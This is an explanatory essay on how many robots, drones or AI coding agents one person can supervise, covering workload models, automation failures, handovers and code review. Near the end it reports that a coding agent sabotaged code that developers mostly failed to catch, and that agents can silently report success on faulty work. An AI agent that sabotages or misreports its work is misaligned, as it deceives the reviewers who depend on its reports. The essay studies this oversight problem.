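Julie Adams of Oregon State University, the first author of the ASSURE report, had already watched people direct far larger teams. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe a military exercise in November 2021 and conclude that one person can.

The exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The swarm combined small drones with wheeled robots. The machines searched the town for coded tags that stood for bombs, enemies and clues, then used the clues to find and secure a target. Some tags could disable a robot.

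One person, the swarm commander, directed the robots using a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of them. The commander could start a prepared plan, which sent out dozens of robots at once, or issue a new order, such as inspecting a building. Software could choose suitable robots for the order, and each robot then planned its own route. The ratio of one commander to 100 robots excludes the other people who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the communications.

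Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Their results show what very experienced users can do, but give little idea of how an ordinary operator would manage.

To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The program combined them with a value for visual workload and calculated a total every five seconds. A total of 60 or more counted as overload. McGrogan and Schneider also used 60 as the threshold for their Predator pilots, but the pilots' scores could reach the hundreds, so the two thresholds aren't equivalent.

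Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached the threshold. That is 3.1%, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.)

The figure is less reliable than it looks because some of its inputs weren't measured. The commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from an IMPRINT Pro model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The estimate therefore couldn't rise when a commander had too much to look at, although one of the two commanders considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range, which fed into the estimates of both auditory and cognitive workload.

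Other errors push the estimate up. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander rated their stress near the top of the scale, and the program estimated a very high physical workload even though the commander was hardly moving. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress raising the commander's heart and breathing rates.

They report that the commanders completed their missions despite the periods of overload. This is evidence that brief overload needn't ruin a mission, but they don't compare the commanders' performance above and below the threshold, so it's unclear whether performance starts to suffer at 60.

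The "hundred robots" were not all active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and many robots were soon out of action. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 real robots ready, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles.

### Small swarms, high workload

The number of robots turns out to be a poor guide to how often the commanders were overloaded. The table compares seven of the shifts, calling the commanders A and B:

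| Shift | Commander | Robots available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | A | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | B | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 16 November, 10:00 (visitors) | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | A | 31 real | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | B | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | A and B together | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (A only) |

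The highest share of overload came with one of the smallest swarms. Two hours earlier, the same commander had been in overload a tenth as often with three times as many robots. There were two commanders and each mission was different, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of swarm size, but they suggest that other factors mattered more.

The same pattern appeared within a single shift. On 17 November the mobile network kept failing. Commander B had the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, while trying to issue orders through the faulty system, with at most about 30 simulated robots to direct. Half an hour later, the system was working and B had more than 100 simulated robots carrying out orders. B's workload rose but stayed mostly in the normal range.

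Both commanders said that choosing robots one by one added to their workload. Commander A felt "red lined" when A couldn't trust the software to choose. In one shift the software could assign real and simulated drones to the same order, so A had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. A also said that the positions on the display were once at least half a minute out of date. Conversations with teammates also added to the workload, because the commanders had to stop, work out what someone wanted and then find their place again.

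### Counting calls for help

An operator's workload depends on how many separate decisions the machines require, and a swarm can need fewer than a handful of drones. In this invented example, every order and every call for help takes the operator one minute:

| Team | Routine orders | Calls for help | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drones, directed separately | One per drone every 5 minutes | None | 80% |
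| 100 robots in 5 groups | One per group every 15 minutes | One per robot every 10 hours | 50% |
| 100 robots in 5 groups | One per group every 15 minutes | One per robot every 2 hours | 117% |

The operator of the first swarm is less busy than the operator of the four drones. The second swarm is identical to the first except that its robots need help more often, and no operator could keep up with it. Grouping the robots keeps routine orders from increasing with the size of the swarm, but requests for help still increase. A large ratio therefore depends on how well the robots can solve their own problems, and a test with reliable robots is weak evidence of how many less reliable ones an operator could control.

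Researchers at a 2025 meeting on flying several drones at once reported that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*. Samantha Emerson, who leads that project for Aptima, told DRONELIFE (2026) that the ideal ratio of operators to aircraft depends on more than the number of aircraft.

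This appears to contradict ASSURE's statement that the number of drones is a primary driver, but the operators had different jobs. ASSURE's delivery supervisor mostly watches drones, so a larger fleet means more to scan. An operator who must talk to controllers or crew members can run out of time with far fewer aircraft, as the NASA study of air taxis found with radio calls.

### Where the rules stand

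The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review, four days before its legal deadline. The details below come from the August 2025 proposal and may change.

The proposal's limits on the size of some fleets do not set how many drones one person may supervise. The law firm Pillsbury gives examples of 100 drones for a company delivering parcels under the simpler type of permit, and 25 for farming or surveying. A company could stay within the limit of 100 with one supervisor or with twenty. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA would consider plans to fly multiple drones case by case.

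The proposal also moves responsibility from individual pilots to companies. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a company would need an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. A guide by the company SkyTrade says a flight needs a coordinator only if the drone manufacturer's instructions require one. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says manufacturers would develop the operating limits for their aircraft. A limit on drones per person might therefore end up in the manufacturer's instructions and vary with how much help each type of drone needs. That would make more sense than a single national ratio, provided someone tests the limits with ordinary operators.

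The FAA has paid for workload models, but no published rule appears to accept one on its own as proof that a ratio is safe. ASSURE's report carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy, and ASSURE's researchers concluded that the FAA needs answers to further questions before it can write substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

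## Automation failures, handovers and idle periods

One person can watch a large fleet only while the drones solve most of their own problems. Most performance models represent this automation only as lower demand on the operator. The LHX analysts assumed that no equipment would fail, and the fan-out formulas use average times, which rare failures barely change.

Suppose the operator of the two search drones gets software that plans routes around storms. Checking a route takes 10 seconds, while planning one by hand took 60. But one route in 500 leads into the storm, and an operator who has come to trust the software takes an extra 90 seconds to notice. Averaged over all 500 routes, that delay adds less than 0.2 seconds to each, so the time spent on routes still falls by 83%. Judged by that average, the software is a clear success, even though the operator may have lost a drone because of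 it.

### Better in routine, worse in failure

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 16 experiments on automation that occasionally failed. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which is higher if the software does more of the work or takes on later stages of it, such as choosing or carrying out an action rather than only interpreting information. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and generally had a lower workload, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers compare this to a taller tree falling harder, and call it the lumberjack analogy.

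The fall has several causes. People stop checking a system that nearly always works. When they do check, they understand less of what they see, because they haven't been making the decisions that led up to it. Their manual skills also fade with disuse. The more reliable the system, the rarer and more surprising its failures. Researchers call the totally unexpected ones black swans.

A NASA-funded group that included Wickens built these findings into three design tools. Each tool has a model of noticing that estimates whether and how soon a person will spot a change on a display. The estimate depends on how conspicuous and expected the change is, how far it is from where the person is looking, and how busy the person is. Because workload is only one input, the model can predict a missed warning even when the operator isn't overloaded.

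The Automation Design Advisor Tool assesses designs for the flight management system, the computer that airline pilots use to plan and fly a route. This computer has many modes and can switch between them without a command from the pilot, often showing the change only as a three- or four-letter code. A pilot who misses the code may think the automation has failed when it is working as designed. The designer recreates the cockpit layout in the tool, which marks likely problems with traffic-light colours. The tool penalises mode changes that are faint, off to one side, unexpected or likely to come at a busy moment. It also scores how complicated the modes are and how clearly the display shows their effect on the flight path.

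Five experts tested the tool by rating three flight management systems. They ranked an older system with known problems last, a newer one second, and one that human factors specialists had designed to fix such problems first. This matched the expected order but is weak evidence for the tool. A random ranking would match one time in six, the experts may have known the systems' reputations, and nobody measured whether pilots missed fewer mode changes with the better-rated designs.

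The second tool, MIDAS-FAST, deals with a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. The operator can steer by hand, steer with a recommended path on the display, or let an autopilot move the arm. The tool predicts how often the operator will look at the displays that would reveal a wrong movement. With the autopilot, the arm moves more smoothly and the operator expects fewer failures, so the tool predicts fewer looks.

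In an experiment with 36 highly trained people, more automation improved routine control and reduced workload but made people worse at detecting and managing failures. The tool's predictions of how people would respond to failures correlated with the results at 0.97, but that correlation is based on only three conditions, and three pairs of random numbers would correlate that strongly about 8% of the time. Earlier research had already shown the direction of the effect.

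S-PRINT, the third tool, adds failures to the IMPRINT simulation program. Its operator moves the robotic arm while monitoring the system that controls the air in an astronaut's cabin. Four factors change how well the operator responds to a failure: the degree of automation, whether the operator expects a failure, how noticeable the warning is, and whether the software gives wrong advice or none. The last factor matters because an operator may notice that advice is missing but can follow bad advice without realising anything is wrong.

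The researchers tested S-PRINT with software that normally diagnosed faults in the air system and explained how to repair them. At the end of the experiment, the software unexpectedly gave no help. S-PRINT predicted the time to detect and repair a fault with and without this help, at two levels of workload. Across these four conditions, the predictions correlated with the observed times at 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair.

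A correlation of 0.99 would rarely arise by chance, even with four points. But, as with the Black Hawk predictions, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted times were accurate. A designer needs accurate times to judge whether an operator can save a drone in 30 seconds.

Surprise is also hard to study because an experiment can present each person with an unexpected failure only once. After that, the person watches for another. A designer who uses S-PRINT has to describe a failure before the tool can predict the operator's response, so the tool can help with failures that surprise the operator only if the designer has anticipated them.

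### What a handover costs

Some systems use adaptive automation to keep the operator involved. It takes over a task when the operator is too busy and returns it when the workload drops. In a simple workload model, the task's demand disappears at the handover and reappears when the operator takes the task back. The model leaves out the effort of working out what has changed and what to do next.

Rowan (2023) looked for this effort in three experiments for a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. Each experiment had 40 participants, mostly military officers. They used a NASA test program that combines four tasks: tracking a target with a joystick, monitoring instruments, answering radio calls and managing fuel pumps.

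In the first experiment, people did everything by hand. In the second, they did one run with manual tracking and another with automatic tracking. Automatic tracking lowered their average workload rating from 56 to 38 out of 100. But people scored lower and showed more physical signs of effort in whichever run came first, which suggested they needed time to adjust to a new situation.

Only the third experiment included handovers during a run. Tracking passed between the person and the software after 5, 10 and 15 minutes of a 20-minute session. Rowan compared people's pupil size, which increases with mental effort, before and after each handover. Pupils were larger in the 5, 15 and 30 seconds after a handover than in the same length of time before it, but the difference was not statistically significant over periods of a minute or more.

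Rowan concluded that a handover can raise workload for up to 30 seconds. The exact duration is uncertain because each longer period includes the shorter ones, so if pupils widened for only the first 10 seconds, the 30-second average would still be higher. People also rated their workload 30 seconds before and after each change, but the differences Rowan reports are between manual and automatic tracking and between light and heavy workload, so they provide little evidence about the handover itself.

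Performance didn't change measurably around the handovers. The program averaged its scores over five seconds, which could have hidden a brief lapse. Alternatively, people may have coped by working harder for a while.

### Adding the handover to the model

Rowan's correction was to add a "state transition" task to the IMPRINT model for the 30 seconds around each handover. The task has its own demand of 7.6, spread over several resources. This table shows the effect on the demand of tracking alone, before the model adds the other tasks and any conflict between them:

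| Situation | Simple model | With the transition task |
|---|---|---|
| Steady manual tracking | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Software has just taken over | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Person has just taken tracking back | 11.3 | 18.9 |

With the correction, the operator gets most of the relief only after the transition. Taking the task back is harder than doing it continuously, and could push a busy operator past an overload threshold that the simple model never reaches. The average predicted workload over the 20 minutes rises only from about 29 to between 30 and 31, so a designer looking only at the average would hardly notice the difference.

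The size of the correction is still a guess. The experts who supplied ratings for the other tasks had never experienced such handovers, so Rowan used IMPRINT's standard descriptions to choose the numbers. Rowan built the corrected model after the last experiment and had no new data to test it on. The model also treats taking over a task the same as handing one over, although taking over a task that one hasn't been following is probably harder.

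Some people didn't realise that a handover had happened. Six people in the second experiment were wrong about whether they or the software was tracking, so Rowan added training. In the third experiment, 15 of the 40 still failed to notice at once that the software was tracking, despite six visible or audible cues. Someone who misses this change may keep working the joystick with no effect. Wrongly believing that the software is tracking is more dangerous, because then nobody is tracking. The corrected model covers neither mistake, since it assumes the operator always knows who has the task.

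Designers of adaptive automation also have to decide when it should switch off. In *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking Strategies*, Rusnock (2013) simulated an operator who watches reports from several unmanned vehicles for threats and changes. Leaving the automation on for a fixed time reduced workload more than switching it off when workload fell below a set level, but the second rule was better for situation awareness. The model's workload predictions had correlated closely with real people's ratings, but the switching rules were compared only in simulation.

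The work added by handovers is another reason to avoid frequent switching. With Rowan's numbers, automatic tracking saves 9.6 units of demand while it is on, but each of the two handovers adds 7.6 units for 30 seconds. The automation must therefore stay on for at least 47 seconds before it saves more work than it creates. A system that switches it on for every brief peak in workload could easily make the operator busier.

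### Too little to do

An operator with reliable automation may go a long time without being needed. If their mind wanders, they may not know what the drones have been doing when one suddenly needs help. Most of the measures in these models would still rate the idle period as ideal, because utilisation is low and every resource has spare capacity. A model that subtracts demand from a fixed capacity will class the operator as ready, even though an inattentive operator isn't using that capacity.

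Fei Gao, in doctoral research at MIT, built a model in which an operator's attention falls when there is too little to do, and the operator then responds less well to events. Gao compared the model with data from three experiments. One, on searching for targets with unmanned vehicles, supported the predicted fall in attention. Another, on monitoring a nuclear plant, supported the prediction that less attentive people handle an emergency worse. The third, on tracking targets in a defence task, supported the prediction that inattention does more harm when the task is difficult. Because each experiment tested a different part of the model, they are weaker evidence for the model as a whole than for its separate parts.

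Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory simulated a long, quiet drone mission in which 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours, with about two events a minute. If each event took 10 seconds, the students were busy for only about a third of the time. Their average workload rating was 32 or 40 out of 100, depending on how reliable their software was.

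The students' two main jobs were to count green diamonds on a map and to check whether software had correctly picked out enemy tanks in a photograph. The software suggested an answer to both. It was right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. The researchers chose figures on either side of 70% because Wickens and Dixon had concluded from 20 earlier studies that software less reliable than that tends to be worse than no software.

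With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held steady for the first 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. At its largest, the drop had an effect size of 2, where 0.8 counts as large. Accuracy returned to its starting level in the last 15 minutes. The group with more reliable software had a smaller and shorter decline. Both groups let more pictures expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes, and by the end they felt much less engaged.

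The late recovery is hard to explain if the students had run out of a mental resource, since they were still working. The researchers suggest that resources ran down slowly, but that the students made an extra effort when they saw on the map that the drones were nearly finished. If so, their attention depended partly on motivation, as it may have when Wickens and colleagues offered drone pilots cash prizes.

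The timing of the decline is less certain than its size suggests. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures for each task, so a few difficult ones could produce a dip. Everyone had the same light workload, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse over a busier two hours.

### Trust that changes over time

On the tank task, students agreed with the software less as they tired, although the researchers had expected them to agree more because it takes less effort. Given the software's accuracy, they agreed too often at first and too seldom by the end. This happened even in the group whose software was right 87% of the time, where agreeing was an easy way to score well. The researchers think judging the software's advice had become one more task, which tired students dropped.

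Agreement is an imperfect measure of trust, however, because some of the drop in agreement could come from students paying less attention. The tank question had two possible answers, so a student who stopped looking and guessed would agree with the software half the time, while a careful student would agree with the better software 87% of the time.

Either way, reliance changed during the shift while the software's reliability stayed much the same. S-PRINT's reliability factor depends on whether the operator expects a failure, so it accounts for the large difference between the two groups but not for the change within each group during the shift. Measuring reliance in the first half hour would therefore have given a wrong estimate for the second hour.

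Giving the operator more to do may sometimes work better than taking work away. In an earlier drone simulation lasting about half an hour, people became worse at detecting threat warnings over time. In 2007, Parsons, Warm and colleagues found no such decline in a version where people who detected a threat could then destroy it with the mouse. A workload model would count that extra step only as added demand.

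## AI software agents: can the models be carried over?

People who supervise AI agents often start another agent to avoid sitting idle. An AI agent here means a program built on a large language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing and testing code. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Running three at a time was most common, and the participants typically added agents when they would otherwise have been waiting.

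Supervising AI software agents resembles a drone operator's job in that an agent works alone for a while, then needs a person, and waits if that person is busy. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the person's role shifts from giving commands to deciding which agents deserve scarce attention. It is less clear whether the models built for vehicles describe what the person does while attending to an agent.

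### A NATO proposal from 2017

One early attempt to carry a cockpit model over to software came from a NATO workshop in Prague in October 2017. The subject was software agents that would defend military networks faster than a person could react. In the workshop's report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), three participants propose a "cognitive resource management model" for operators who can't always communicate with their agents, for instance because they have to limit radio transmissions. They adapted it from a model of how pilots economise on mental effort, which the company Thales had tried out in a demonstration cockpit. It has four levels:

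| Level | What the agent does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflexes | Acts at once, possibly without reporting | Knows the reflexes in advance but can't override them |
| 2. Routines | Follows an order, or a default if no order arrives | Knows the defaults and can override some when there is a link |
| 3. Shared plans | Stops at set points until outside information arrives | Helps supply what the agent can't find out itself |
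| 4. Delegation | Reports that it can't do something and hands it on | Takes the task over, or expects another agent to |

The proposal aimed to save the operator's mental resources for the decisions that need them. But it includes no demands, capacities or overload threshold, so it can't predict how many agents one person could handle. It is closer to the six levels of Swedish drone traffic than to the LHX model. Its authors called it the most controversial part of their plan because it matched human mental processes to software processes only by analogy. They also warned that people and agents together are harder to model than agents alone, since both adapt.

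### The job in five parts

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of an agent that is building the checkout for an online shop and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Supervising that agent breaks down into five parts:

| Part | In the checkout example | Resources it mainly draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | Describe how prices, discounts and refunds should work | Decision-making, knowledge of the shop |
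| Answering questions | Decide whether the discounts combine | Working memory, decision-making |
| Reviewing the result | Read the code and try some awkward orders | Time, visual attention, programming expertise |
| Correcting it | Explain the fault to the agent, or fix it by hand | Programming expertise, working memory |
| Accepting it or not | Decide whether real customers can use it | Decision-making, knowledge of what could go wrong |

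The last column is a judgement, like the Army analysts' ratings but without the numbers.

Much of the operator's work comes before the agent starts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it.

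An agent may never ask about details the person leaves out of the specification. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research on AI-generated charts in which models made consequential choices that users hadn't specified and didn't notice. A hasty specification therefore saves time at the start but leaves more for the reviewer to catch.

People can struggle to answer well the questions that do reach them. According to *From Control to Foresight* (2026), people who have to approve an agent's next step often can't see what it will lead to. If they are supervising several agents, they may also not remember what came before that step. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't recall, or even find, the instructions given in another.

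Reviewing takes time because agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for coding agents, against about 5 for an average adult reader. Reviewers therefore take shortcuts, and some developers in Dhanorkar's study treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Accepting the work may take a single click, so a model that measures demand in seconds would assign almost no demand to that decision, even though the review is done to support it.

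### Faster agents, same reviewer

In the fan-out formula, the time an agent works alone counts as neglect time, and the time a person spends reviewing its work counts as interaction time. In an example with invented figures, an agent works alone for 30 minutes and review takes 10, so one person can serve 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4 agents. If a newer agent finishes the same work in 6 minutes and review still takes 10, the number of agents falls to 6 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.6.

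| | Slower agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone for | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Review takes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fan-out | 4 | 1.6 |
| Pieces reviewed per hour with one agent | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Most pieces one person can review per hour | 6 | 6 |

One fast agent gets more than twice as much work through review as one slow agent, even though its fan-out is lower. But the reviewer can't review more than six pieces an hour, and two fast agents are enough to reach that limit. If the reviewer keeps all four agents after the upgrade, output stays at six pieces an hour, and each finished piece now waits 24 minutes for review.

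From then on, output depends on the review. Cutting each review from 10 minutes to 5 would double the limit from 6 to 12 pieces an hour. If reviews still take 10 minutes but a third of the reviewed pieces have to go back to the agent, each accepted piece takes one and a half reviews on average, and the limit falls from 6 to 4 an hour.

Another option is to check only some of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At ten minutes a review, a person could cover about 15 pieces of work an hour from the first system and 20 from the second. Presumably the second was better at signalling which of its results were doubtful. Accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much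 review an agent will need.

Waiting for the operator usually does less harm with software agents than with drones. A neglected drone keeps flying, even towards a storm, while an agent that has finished or asked a question can often stop. The wait then mainly causes delay, unless the agent is working on a live system.

### How many agents people run

Long and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on people working with several agents. Sixteen people from a company's research and engineering staff had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, once with their usual kind of coding tools and once with added software. This software planned which jobs could run in parallel, kept a log of each agent's work and showed which agent needed attention.

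| Average | Without the software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows weren't statistically significant. People got much better at noticing that an agent needed them, and delays in noticing caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. They didn't feel much better at responding. One participant said the software encouraged them to keep going and made them less likely to inspect the work deeply.

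The peak of 3.25 agents isn't a measured human limit. Two of the six jobs changed the same file and another had to wait for a fourth job's result, so only four could sensibly run at once. These dependencies also violate the fan-out formula's assumption that vehicles are independent. One interviewed developer had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

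More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to review the code. The results therefore show how many agents people kept working for 20 minutes. They would probably have managed fewer if they had also had to check the agents' work.

Surveys offer larger samples but weaker evidence. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers and linked intensive oversight of AI to mental fatigue and slower decisions. The newsletter *AI Brain Fry* reports from the same research that productivity starts to drop when people use three or more AI tools at once. But a tool isn't necessarily an agent, and people may use more tools because they already have too much work.

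### When should an agent interrupt?

While a person answers one agent's question, the other agents wait. Foster argues that agents need rules for when to stop and ask, and that these rules should weigh the burden of an interruption against the risk of an irreversible mistake. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues worked out part of this tradeoff mathematically.

In their model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each of a series of equal time periods, an agent can search old records for the information, do "independent work" that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on meanwhile, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first. In each period, the person has a fixed probability of being available and answers at most one question. A central program is given all the probabilities and makes every choice to minimise the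 total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to have less reason to ask early, but in the model it can have more. Suppose a period of delay, a question and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is an even chance that the records contain the information, and if they do, one search will find it. The expected total costs are:

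| Independent work left | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work can search first without delaying anything. If it still has a period of work left, it should ask the person at once, because the person can answer while it works, whereas searching would take time from that work. It should search only if the person is unavailable. With this approach, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

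The saving in this example is small, about 1%, and depends on the price of the person's time. Searching first would be cheaper again if an answer from the person cost more than 1.2 instead of 1. The tendency extends beyond this example. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra period of work raised the best expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

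They also proved that no method of scoring each question separately can always put the questions in the best order. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which only the person can resolve. In their example, the person should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the answer in the records and leave the person free for C.

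Their proposed rule estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They then tried it with language-model agents that chose suppliers for a purchasing manager, simulated by a script that always gave the right answer. The agents made no mistakes, and the rule had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with simpler policies in one.

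The model covers only one of the five parts of the job, and it leaves out the most awkward case, in which an agent guesses instead of asking. A real agent that guesses whether the discounts combine saves the person from answering a question but may leave an error for the reviewer to find. Wang and colleagues list guessing as a subject for future work and warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask questions.

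### Does supervising agents reduce the ability to do it?

Most performance models treat the operator's capacity as fixed, at least for the length of a mission. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that using agents reduces that capacity. According to the paper, agents produce more than a person can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People who hand over the work also get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognising mistakes.

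They add that the damage could spread to the agents. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves anything fluent rewards work that looks convincing, even if it is wrong.

The cited evidence is uneven. The most relevant research is on experienced developers, who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. The evidence for a loss of skill comes mostly from older research into automation, studies of chatbots and other AI tools, and people's own reports. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that they would miss a fault in a program. The argument is plausible, and the research on drones and cockpits is consistent with it, but nobody can yet say how fast skills decline.

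One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

Better displays may solve only part of the problem, because an explanation can be wrong and still persuade people to agree with the agent. In an experiment described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

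Their remedies include breaks, regular practice without AI, and asking people to record their view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. This is a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, but it would also measure the share of errors that get through, which the fan-out formula does not include.

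### When nobody can see the error

Neglect time ends when performance is no longer acceptable. An operator can see on the map when a drone has left its route, but an agent that misunderstands the coupon rule after 2 minutes may carry on for another 28 and report success. Its neglect time is then 2 minutes, which with a 10-minute review gives a fan-out of 1.2. An operator who doesn't find the error would count all 30 minutes and calculate a fan-out of 4.

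Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find such errors. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a single coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that the checks did not detect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

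People found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. With an agent that works alone for 30 minutes, those times would give a fan-out of 3.8 for people who caught the fault and 6.2 for people who missed it, so judging reviewers by fan-out would favor the people who miss faults.

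Monitoring the reviewer's heart and breathing with a watch wouldn't have helped in this experiment, because the measurements didn't distinguish caught faults from missed ones. The share of time people spent not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, was a better sign.

The limiting resource may also be the reviewer's knowledge, which the vehicle models barely include. Beginners caught 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If a reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise a fault, giving them fewer agents or more time may not help. Kondraske's rule, under which a surplus of one capacity can't make up for a shortage of another, fits this case better than fan-out does.

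Attention still mattered. People caught 28% of the silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen their first results. They caught half of the silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and practice may explain part of the improvement, but nobody's programming knowledge can have changed much in an hour or so. People may be less alert outside the laboratory, because vigilance tends to fall when failures are rare, and four of the six tasks here contained a fault.

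Alerts may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitoring program warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Expertise also affects neglect time, the other half of the fan-out formula. Anthropic found that the more people knew about the subject of a session, the more work the agent did per instruction. An expert may therefore be able to leave the same agent alone for longer than a beginner, as well as being better at checking what it did. Analysts could at least try to measure a drone's neglect time as a property of the vehicle, but for AI agents they would have to measure it for each combination of person, agent and kind of task.
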